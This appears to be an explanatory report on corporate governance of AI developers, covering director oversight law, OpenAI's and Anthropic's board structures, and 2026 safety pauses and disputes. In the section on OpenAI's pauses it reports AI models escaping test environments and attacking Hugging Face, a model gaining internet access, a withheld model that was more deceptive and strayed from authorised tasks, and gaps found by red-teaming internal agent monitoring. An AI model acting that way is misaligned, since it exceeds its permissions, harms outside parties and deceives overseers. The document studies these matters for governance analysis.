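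Boeing's directors faced a similar claim after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In September 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed most of the case to go ahead. The D&O Diary (2021) reports that the shareholders had sufficiently alleged that the board had no safety oversight mechanisms before the first crash and ignored warning signs between the two crashes.

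In the settlement, Boeing received $237.5 million and agreed to create a board committee on aerospace safety, separate the roles of chair and chief executive, and have at least three directors with knowledge of aviation, engineering or product safety.

In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a Boeing aircraft at about 15,000 feet. Workers had removed its bolts for a repair and had neither replaced them nor recorded the removal (Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, 2026, *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*). Shareholders sued again, arguing that the directors had ignored red flags. They cited dozens of reports to the board about defective parts, inexperienced workers and poor records.

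Zurn dismissed the claims on 13 August 2026. The reports showed that the directors were monitoring safety, and many had nothing to do with the door plug. Zurn repeated the defendants' point that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". To support a claim, a warning must be clear enough for directors to see that the company is breaking the law or heading for serious harm. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) adds that a company's earlier safety failures do not lower this standard, at least where the underlying risks differ.

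#### How the duty might apply to AI

No Delaware court had decided a Caremark claim about AI risk by May 2026, according to Bongiorno and colleagues. Existing cases suggest that an AI company's directors would be vulnerable to such a claim if they had no system for learning about dangerous models, as Blue Bell's directors allegedly had none for learning about contaminated ice cream. If they received regular safety reports, discussed them and approved a release that turned out badly, the 2026 Boeing decision would probably help them.

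Whether directors are liable for failing to monitor AI risk would depend largely on how a court classified the risk. Delaware judges distinguish between breaking the law, which directors may never knowingly allow, and business risk, which they may choose to accept. By 2022, no Delaware court had imposed liability solely for failing to monitor business risk, although one judge said that year that an "extreme hypothetical" might justify it. *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, says some uses of AI could plausibly qualify because the harm could be so severe.

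Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* (2026) argues that companies that build self-improving AI without adequate monitoring have made a deliberate economic choice, because monitoring is expensive and qualified experts are scarce, and that such a choice is easier to call bad faith than an accidental lapse. The argument is persuasive if directors knew that there was no serious monitoring. It is weaker if they paid for some monitoring and judged that more was not worth the cost, because courts usually treat that kind of decision as business judgment.

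Legislation can turn a commercial risk into a legal one. California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about a developer's compliance with its own safety framework (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). If directors learn that staff are ignoring the framework while the company claims to follow it, the company has probably broken the law, and the directors can no longer treat the matter as a commercial choice. However, the developer can still weaken the framework's promises.

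Even a successful Caremark claim would do little for the public directly, because shareholders bring the case on the company's behalf and any damages normally go to the company. Trials are also extremely rare. An $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers, which went to trial in July 2025, was perhaps the first involving a public company's director to get that far, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog. The duty gives directors a good reason to set up a reporting system and pay attention to it, but does not make them choose safety over profit when reports arrive.

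### Are AI boards worse than other boards?

In several respects, AI company boards face the same oversight problem as boards of businesses whose technology is easy to understand. Market Basket's chief executive refused to give directors his mobile number and limited almost all contact with them to formal meetings. Blue Bell made only food, yet its directors allegedly had no regular process for hearing about food safety.

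Good oversight does not prevent every disaster. By the time a door plug failed on one of Boeing's planes, the company's directors discussed safety at every board meeting. Their safety committee, made up of independent directors with relevant expertise, met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The workers who left out the plug's bolts were many levels below anyone the directors would normally speak to. Critics who expect an AI company's board to prevent all serious accidents are asking for more than boards achieve in much older industries.

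Some AI boards have a formal advantage because investors cannot vote out most of their directors. McDonnell and Rozenshtein compare these structures with the foundations that own many businesses in Denmark. Studies generally find that such businesses do as well financially as comparable companies, often with somewhat less risk and more long-term stability. The more limited evidence on their social effects suggests that they do at least as well as ordinary companies. Nonprofit control can therefore work, though few foundation-owned businesses are likely to need new capital as urgently as an AI developer does.

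Other comparisons are less favourable to AI companies. Investigators could trace Boeing's accident to missing bolts, but engineers may be unable to explain why an AI model behaved dangerously. Schuett judged AI developers' risk assessment methods much less sophisticated than those in aviation or nuclear power. AI companies also face fierce competition for researchers, and their worst accidents could harm far more people than any accident caused by an aircraft or food company.

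The unusual technology is one reason AI boards struggled, but another seems to be that their companies had not adopted ordinary risk management tools. When Schuett wrote, the leading AI developers did not seem to have a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit team, all of which are established practice elsewhere. That assessment relied on public information, so some companies may have had arrangements they did not disclose.

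### What advisory boards can add

Companies can appoint outside advisers to make up for directors' lack of expertise. The failures of Google's council in 2019 and Axon's ethics board in 2022, described earlier, show the limits of this approach.

Google closed its council before the members could give much advice. Axon's board had operated for three years, but its members had no vote on the drone plan, so their strongest protest was to resign. Resignations attract public attention, but they also remove critics from the board. Schuett and colleagues report that Axon set up a new council in late 2022 to give feedback on a limited number of products "through a racial equity and ethics lens".

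An ethics board is more useful if it reports directly to the board of directors, preferably to a committee responsible for risk. Schuett and colleagues add that the directors must be willing and able to act on what they hear. Like directors, many advisers are part-time and lack the specialised skill to review a company's risk management. An ethics board may even do harm if other teams assess risks less thoroughly because they expect it to catch mistakes.

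### Proposed remedies

#### Internal audit

Schuett's main proposal is an internal audit team that is independent of senior managers and reports directly to the board. Many listed companies already divide responsibility for risk into three "lines". At an AI developer, the first line would be the teams that build and release models and manage the resulting risks. The second would be specialists who advise and challenge them. Internal auditors would form the third line, checking whether the other two were doing their jobs.

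If the chief risk officer told the board that a model was safe to release, the head of internal audit would tell the directors how far to trust the method behind that conclusion. The audit team could attend meetings, interview staff and review documents to find out whether the company was following its safety framework or only completing the paperwork. These checks matter most when the framework calls for a pause, because everyone whose project would stop has a reason to conclude that the safeguards are good enough.

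Schuett acknowledges several limits of internal audit. Audits create friction and may delay releases. Senior managers can informally influence auditors who are officially independent, so companies need external checks too. Few people know both AI and auditing, and there was no established method for auditing the most advanced AI. Studies in other industries link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but no leading AI developer seemed to have an internal audit team, so nobody could show that one works for AI.

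Schuett concedes that it is also hard to say what an audit team would have changed at OpenAI in 2023. It might have given the directors first-hand evidence about the disputed safety review, but it could not have persuaded Microsoft to withdraw its job offer. Schuett concludes that developers should not "grade their own homework" and that regulation will eventually be necessary, possibly including a legal duty to have internal auditors.

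#### Protected channels for staff

Employees often know about a problem long before the directors do, but may stay silent out of loyalty or fear. Internal auditors or an ethics board could receive their concerns in confidence and pass them to the directors. According to ZwillGen, California's Senate Bill 53 now requires developers of the most advanced models to set up anonymous internal channels through which certain employees can report concerns about catastrophic risk.

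A reporting channel works only if people trust it. Schuett and colleagues say that staff must know about it and that at least one of the people running it needs relevant experience. They warn that a badly handled case could easily make matters worse. After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing created a confidential reporting programme, and its directors received regular updates on how it was working. Shareholders who sued in 2024 still described several accounts of retaliation against whistleblowers, and they did not allege that the board had known about them.

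#### Expertise on the board

Fan and Nguyen propose amending company law to require every AI startup to have a board committee on AI safety. The committee would make some directors clearly responsible for safety, and the law would stop companies from abolishing it when it became inconvenient. Its value would depend on who sat on it and what they could find out. It would not change the bargaining power of staff and investors.

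Stix and colleagues propose a more specialised body to oversee models that a company uses internally, supported by a team that monitors how staff and AI systems use them. They call this a "first prototype" and would combine it with other safeguards, because any single one may fail. They also acknowledge that outsiders know little about internal use, which makes it hard to design rules for it.

McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest that governments could appoint one or a few directors, or observers without a vote. Regulators would gain information and some influence over decisions, and these directors would not owe their seats to managers or investors. They do not propose a government majority, because state control of private companies brings its own problems and might slow innovation. They think the greatest danger of unusual company structures is perhaps that regulators may feel reassured by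 them and provide less oversight than the public needs.

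## What powers do the boards have now, and how did they fare in 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic have changed their governance since 2023, and each now has a body outside ordinary management that has some power to intervene. In 2026, OpenAI paused training twice and withheld a new model, while Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause and later sold shares to the public. A company can slow down, or refuse to, without its board telling it to, so it matters in each case whether directors, managers, staff or a government made the decision.

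### OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Foundation owns 26% of the business. In an ordinary company, the other shareholders could outvote an owner of that size, but the Foundation has control because it can appoint and remove every director of OpenAI Group.

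A memorandum agreed with California's attorney general, whose office supervises charities in the state, protects this arrangement. It set conditions for the attorney general not to oppose the restructuring, and it confirms the Foundation's authority over directors. It also explicitly authorizes the Safety and Security Committee to require changes to safety procedures and to halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

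The committee can therefore stop a model that has passed every test in OpenAI's safety framework, for instance if its members think the tests missed something. OpenAI would probably find this power harder to withdraw than an ordinary company policy, because it made the commitment to a state official.

Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But many of the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, and Aprill said "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The Foundation's stake in the company adds to the temptation, because the Foundation has more to spend on charity when the company is worth more.

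Two members of the committee are somewhat removed from the business, as neither has a vote on the commercial board. The chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), joined the Foundation's board and the committee in September 2026. He is also an observer on the commercial board.

Christiano brings the OpenAI board technical expertise that many directors lack. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) described his appointment as neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He wrote that outsiders should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

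### Who decides on a release at OpenAI?

OpenAI's leadership, rather than the committee, makes the first decision on a release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. According to Stokel-Walker, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated alternative makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release.

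Suppose the advisory group recommends three more months of testing and Altman rejects the advice. The release goes ahead unless the committee uses its power to intervene. If its members hear about the disagreement too late, or cannot decide who is right, the model is released as if they had approved it. If the committee had to approve each release, doubt would delay the model instead.

A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, describes how the company meets its obligations under Californian and European Union law. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that bring them within those levels. The company decides what is acceptable, using its own tests and, where it thinks appropriate, the views of outside experts.

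Aprill pointed out that it is hard for outsiders to know how well such a company is governed when it has to publish so little.

### Anthropic's trust, founders and new shareholders

The Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint and remove the directors in four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board. The company created the trust because it thought public benefit status was too weak on its own. As Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains, that status lets directors weigh the public interest but does not make them directly accountable to anyone other than shareholders.

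The trust's power grew over time. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes an original design in which the trustees chose one of five directors, and this number rose to three as time passed or the company raised more money. The trustees also had a right to advance notice of certain major board actions.

The founders gained a separate form of control in November 2026, when Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq stock exchange. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* had reported in August that the company's leaders would have extra votes for the first time. The prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), sets out five classes of shares, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*,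 explains how they fit together:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, and the founders personally | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
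| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects a majority of the board | No |

The founders hold a single Class F share that lets them fill the three seats the trust does not control, so public buyers of Class A shares cannot elect any director against the founders' wishes. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, their share follows the split among Class A holders. The founders' share lapses once their company has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

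This arrangement protects Anthropic from a shareholder revolt, but since the listing, the founders and every employee who owns shares lose money when a delay hurts the share price, and they can see the loss the same day. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) reports a price of $83 a share and net proceeds of about $78.8 billion, plus $26 billion from a private placement. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at that price, although each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake.

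The trustees hold no shares in Anthropic, so they don't have this interest. *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company pays them only for their time.

#### How much can the trust do?

On paper, the trust's four directors could outvote the other three and dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, but in early October 2026 one of the four seats was empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, counted three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. If the board tied, the chief executive had the deciding vote. That was the position before the listing, and the trustees could restore their majority by filling the seat. Still, a vacancy can deprive the trust of its control of the board without any change to its formal powers.

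Commentators also disagree about whether anyone can overrule the trust. loops found nothing in the pre-listing company certificate that would let shareholders do so, and assumed any such mechanism must be in the trust's own agreement, which Anthropic has not published. After reading the prospectus, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

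In 2023, OpenAI's employees helped reverse their board's decision by threatening to leave. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's formal rules give its founders and employees a similar power, because they could defeat the trust by voting, without having to resign.

The trust also has no stated power over models. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to refer decisions about dangerous models to the board. The trustees can choose directors who will insist on making those decisions, but unlike OpenAI's committee, they cannot halt a release themselves.

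The trust therefore depends heavily on its members. The four trustees in October were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth place was vacant. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety, and none of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety. They may still be good at choosing directors and resisting pressure, which is most of their formal role.

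Frazier called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped select the first trustees, which may have preserved the company's mission or made the trust less independent. Trustees now serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

### Google, Meta and SpaceX

Google, Meta and SpaceX, whose AI division makes the Grok chatbot, develop AI inside larger companies with conventional boards, and no nonprofit or trust chooses their directors. These boards can legally stop a project or dismiss a chief executive, but founders hold shares with extra votes and can vote against directors who try.

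Founder control is common among technology companies. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Anthropic is unusual because its founders hold most of the general votes but someone else chooses most of the board.

### What twelve companies have put in writing

A company's safety framework should make clear who can stop a dangerous model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) assesses twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, weighted differently and drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scores every company on every criterion and supports each of the 780 scores with reasons and quotations from the framework.

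The results were low. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, had the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%.

Governance, one of four areas in the study, covered board-level oversight, decision-making, internal advice and challenge, audit, risk culture and transparency, so the score reflects more than the directors' performance. The median company scored 20%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice that any of the twelve had published on each criterion. It would score 75% on governance and 39% on analysing and evaluating risk.

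The gap between 20% and 75% suggests that most companies could improve their governance without waiting for advances in AI research. Companies in established industries already know how to appoint a risk officer or set up an audit team. But the median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was 0%. Anthropic scored 75% on that criterion, and no other company described such a post in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit, the remedy Schuett had proposed for AI developers.

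Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as serious as pausing development. It was often unclear who had the final say or a veto. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, but a violation is hard to prove when the framework only says that the company "may consider" an action.

The study has limits, several of which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. Scoring involves judgment, and a company may do more or less than its framework promises. The assessment measures whether a commitment exists more than how good it is. The scores cover the frameworks as they stood in 2025, and Anthropic, which ranked first, weakened one of its most important commitments two months later.

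### OpenAI's pauses and its withheld model

In the summer of 2026, some of OpenAI's models escaped their test environment, got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* notes that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed cases of their models accessing real organisations during tests.

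OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Axios (August 2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* that OpenAI had announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. The company also tightened its monitoring, which according to eWeek raised the computing needed during development by 20%.

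The August pause fits a rule OpenAI had already written. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards adequate for that level. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first model to receive this rating, and described stronger safeguards for its release. A written rule makes it harder for managers to simply continue development, but OpenAI itself decides when its safeguards are adequate and therefore when development can resume.

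In a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, says the company now trains these models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

During this pause, Altman called for global standards at the UN Security Council and said OpenAI would slow down (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). A few days later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document a training run's safety before continuing it. OpenAI described a full safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence, as an aspiration it was still working towards.

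OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*), and Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said it had fallen short in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks (as cited in Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

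#### Did the board make OpenAI stop?

These decisions are good evidence that OpenAI restrained itself more than once, giving up training time and a planned product launch in a very competitive market. However, the pauses lasted only about two weeks each, and a successor to the withheld model followed within about two months.

These decisions are much weaker evidence about the board. OpenAI announced them in the company's name, and its executives explained them. Under the Preparedness Framework, managers make the first decision on safeguards and releases, so they could have withheld GPT-6.1 Astra without instruction from directors. The Safety and Security Committee may still have played a part. Its members could have privately demanded a pause, or managers could have stopped because they expected the committee to insist. Either would count as successful oversight, but outsiders couldn't distinguish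 it from a decision that managers made alone.

The clearest proof of a board's influence would be a case in which the committee stopped managers who wanted to go ahead. Written reasons from the committee, or minutes of what it asked managers to do, would also help. A claim that the committee failed in 2026 needs evidence that its members knew of a danger and did nothing about it, or did not try to find out whether there was one.

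Christiano joined the board three weeks after the first pause began and less than two weeks before the second. He therefore could not have had a role as a director in the August decision, and the timing is not evidence that he caused the September one.

In another case, a government made or at least prompted the decision. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns, with access approved customer by customer. OpenAI limited the release at first. Because OpenAI was responding to an outside request, its restraint does little to show how well it governs itself.

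### OpenAI's safety staff

The pauses came during a dispute about how OpenAI organises its safety work. The Financial Times reported in August that the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, repeated the report and added that no single team now had a complete overview.

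OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." A spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Next Web, which published Constantin's article, added this response the next day and admitted that it should have sought comment first. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

The two sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are responsible for separate kinds of risk, but disagree about whether this amounts to closing the team. If Jain combines the specialists' findings into one assessment, the directors on the committee may be no worse informed than before. If each specialist reports separately, the directors could find it harder to spot a risk that crosses subjects, such as a self-improving model that is also skilled at hacking.

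The reorganisation appears to have been a management decision. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI described it as streamlining before a share listing. Boards do not normally decide how managers arrange their teams, but a safety committee has good reason to ask how such a change affects the information it receives.

A more serious dispute followed on 9 October, when OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. All three rejected this account and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

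Korbak said that talking to the evaluator METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was how it was done. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Each side has an interest in promoting its own account, and the outcome depends on facts that outsiders can't easily check, such as what information the researchers shared and whether they had permission. A company can have a legitimate reason to dismiss someone who mishandles confidential material, even if that person also raises safety concerns. But the dismissals could affect oversight whichever side is right, because directors depend on staff to report problems, and employees who are unsure why their colleagues lost their jobs may say less.

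OpenAI announced the dismissals as a company decision. Managers normally hire and fire researchers, so the dismissals are weak evidence of what the board wanted. The committee could still ask for the investigation's evidence and decide for itself whether safety staff can speak freely to outside evaluators.

Later in October, METR's review *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* reported gaps in the system OpenAI had been using to monitor its AI agents internally.

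### Anthropic's pause commitments

Anthropic had moved in the other direction in February 2026, when it dropped commitments to pause that had applied regardless of what its competitors did. Earlier versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required the board to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If Anthropic followed that procedure, its directors used their authority to loosen a limit on the company.

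Anthropic holds that slowing down works only if the whole industry does it. Mowshowitz also finds this view in the prospectus. Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it would not slow development on its own. Directors who worry about falling behind less careful rivals are not necessarily neglecting safety.

OpenAI's pauses later that year count against the strongest version of the argument, because a leading developer stopped some of its work on its own and remained competitive. But a two-week pause sets a company back much less than a six-month one, and OpenAI's example does not show that a company could remain competitive after the longer pause. Anthropic did not give up all restraint either. Stan notes that it once withheld a model that had escaped its test environment.

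The February decision became a public issue again on 18 November, the day Anthropic set the price of its shares. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit organisation, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the dropped commitments, according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026). The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

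A long list of signatures is not evidence of how Anthropic's board behaves, and people with such different views probably signed for different reasons. But the company's own documents support part of the accusation. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's main business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Investors need to know this, and they can infer from it that a cautious director would have to oppose the company's main business plan.

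The statement has no legal force, and the public shareholders who bought in that week cannot outvote the founders. But the directors appointed by the trust, with all four of their seats filled, could restore the pause commitment by a majority vote of the board, even if the founders objected.

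## Does a board's failure show that regulating long-term risk is premature?

Set out step by step, the premature-regulation argument is:

1. The board of a leading AI company could not manage the oversight its company needed at the time.
2. Long-term risk is harder to govern than a company's present conduct.
3. Whoever fails at an easier task should not yet attempt a harder one.
4. Regulation of long-term risk should therefore wait.

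No prominent author seems to have defended the whole argument, but several have defended parts of it. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* supports a broad version of the claim about boards. It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic raise money from investors who want profit, then let "self-appointed mission guardians" decide how much profit to give up. It finds only one earlier company with such guardians, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, and judges that arrangement a failure.

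In a November 2023 column, *The ‘AI doomers’ have lost this battle* (online at Today in the Markets), the technology analyst Benedict Evans gave a reason to think long-term risk is hard to govern. He compared AI with the Apollo programme, whose engineers knew how far away the Moon was and how much thrust their rocket had, whereas nobody knows how far away artificial general intelligence is, or whether today's kind of model can get there. An essay in Lawfare comes close to concluding that regulating long-term risk is premature, arguing that premature regulation does more damage than continued study because legal mistakes are hard to correct.

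The claim that failure at an easier task rules out success at a harder one has the least published support. People who make this argument also switch at this step from discussing a company's board to discussing a government, usually without mentioning it.

### What people concluded from November 2023

Commentators disagreed about the lesson of OpenAI's crisis before it was over. Chatham House's *The drama at OpenAI shows that AI governance remains in the hands* (2023) describes how "accelerationists", who want AI to develop faster, defended Sam Altman and scorned the board, while their opponents called for rapid regulation.

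Vinod Khosla, whose venture capital firm had invested in OpenAI, criticized the board in The Information. He argued that "the wrong boards can damage companies" and that the directors' beliefs could have delayed benefits such as free doctors for everyone. Evans was less partisan but also thought the directors had been naive. He noted that "doomers", people who fear that AI could destroy humanity, are often criticized for imagining that one powerful program and a few brilliant engineers can transform the world, and for overlooking how institutions work. He thought the doomers on the board had confirmed this criticism because they "did not know how power works". He expected their failed coup to speed AI up, as OpenAI's business customers looked for other suppliers.

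Evans wrote that there was no right answer to whether people should worry about a danger whose distance they cannot know, and he did not argue that regulation should wait. A newsletter essay, *Disaster Altruism and the Weekend Revolution at OpenAI*, came closer to using the board's failure as an argument against regulation. It presented the crisis as a reason to distrust a wider political movement that wants government control of important technologies. This inference is weak, because the directors' poor handling of a dismissal is not evidence against any beliefs they may have shared with people who favour regulation.

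Others concluded that governments had to act because boards could not. Lostri and colleagues called meaningful self-regulation through clever corporate forms "a chimera". Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who lost their seats, wrote in The Economist in 2024 that they had once believed OpenAI could govern itself. Business Insider's *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted to govern* (2024) quotes their later view that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and their call for effective regulation "now".

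Roberto Tallarita, a corporate governance specialist at Harvard, drew a similar conclusion in his Harvard Business Review article *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023). According to Board Agenda, Tallarita thought good corporate governance could help for a time but could not replace public governance of catastrophic risks. If AI became uncontrollable, it would be too late for a safety-minded board to "pull the plug".

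The crisis also disillusioned Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has given millions to organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that includes many people worried about AI. He told Semafor in *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) that the crisis had shown how fragile voluntary schemes are and that "the world should not rely on such governance working as intended". Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, argued in GZERO's *Like asking the butcher how to test his meat* that companies alone are not the right bodies to govern powerful AI.

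Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who replaced Toner and McCauley as directors, rejected their predecessors' account of events at OpenAI but agreed with them about regulation. *Governance must keep pace with innovation* quotes their statement that in democratic societies "accountability to government and government regulation is essential". People could therefore support external regulation without thinking that the old board had been right about Altman. Such support was not necessarily disinterested. Evans noted that many people in technology suspected OpenAI of wanting rules that would shut out its competitors.

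WilmerHale later found that the board acted because of a breakdown in trust. This weakens Khosla's complaint, which blames the directors' beliefs about AI. Lostri and colleagues had also assumed that the board wanted more caution, but the finding weakens their argument less because their main point is that the directors could not make their decision last.

The events could support such different conclusions because no regulator took part in them, so anyone who drew a lesson about government had to add their own view of what governments can do. Lostri and colleagues declined to say whether top-down regulation was the right strategy overall. They claimed only that if society decides AI needs rules, it cannot trust the industry to supply them.

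### Is present oversight really the easier task?

OpenAI's directors failed because managers gave them unreliable information and the staff were ready to leave. Both problems arose from the directors' position as a private board. A legislature has its own difficulties, but it can pass a law without the loyalty of a company's researchers.

Long-term risk is also harder to regulate because there is less evidence about it. But regulating it includes some fairly easy tasks as well as some very hard ones. A government can require developers to publish their safety frameworks without predicting how future AI will behave, and California already does. Deciding whether a particular future model could escape human control would be far harder. A government that did not know how to do this, and that would have run OpenAI badly, could still require developers to publish their frameworks.

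The argument for delay depends on a single scale of difficulty that doesn't exist, with a company's present conduct near the bottom and everything to do with advanced AI near the top.

### From a private board to the state

Unlike a board's decisions, which bind one company, a law can bind every company in a country. If American law had required the same safety review at every developer in November 2023, any researchers who left OpenAI for Microsoft would have faced that review there too.

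Wioletta Dziuda and colleagues at the University of Chicago built a mathematical model of competition between AI companies. According to UChicago Harris, each company in the model devotes more of its resources to speed and less to safety as more companies join the race. This result follows from the model's assumptions and does not measure how real companies behave. But it points to a problem that a shared rule could ease and no single board can. A national law has a similar weakness, since it may not bind developers in other countries.

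Unlike companies, government officials do not lose money when a safety rule delays a product, but they face lobbying, elections and tight budgets. Toner and McCauley called for regulation but warned that badly designed laws could burden smaller companies. They also warned of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. In a possible example reported by Business Insider, the US Department of Homeland Security announced a board in April 2024 to advise it on AI safety in critical infrastructure. The 22 members included Altman and the chief executives of Nvidia and Alphabet, and some AI ethicists feared that industry would have too much influence.

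Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, has a similar worry. Strine (2025) defends the "enduring importance of external regulation" of how companies use AI and warns against letting corporations undermine it. Governments may well fail to regulate AI properly, but to show that they will, critics need evidence about governments, not about the conduct of OpenAI's directors.

If anything, a board's failure strengthens the case for external regulation. People often defend self-regulation by arguing that companies understand their technology and can respond faster than a legislature. These advantages matter less if companies lack the incentive to act on dangers they understand. Lostri and colleagues compare AI with cybersecurity, where the American government relied on voluntary frameworks even after the dangers of insecure software were obvious. Security experts came to see this as a failure,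 and the Biden administration's cyber strategy called for holding software makers more accountable.

A newspaper comment on OpenAI's turbulent weekend said that developers who cannot govern themselves "should expect to be governed". If self-regulation has failed, the case for an external regulator is easier to make, but the regulator must still do more good than harm.

### Difficulty and deadlines

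Suppose one agency needs two years to fix present oversight and four years to prepare for advanced AI, and can do only one job at a time. If it does the easier job first, it will finish the harder one at the end of the sixth year. That is soon enough if dangerous systems arrive in eight years. If they arrive in five, the agency will be a year late, but starting with the harder job would have made it ready a year early.

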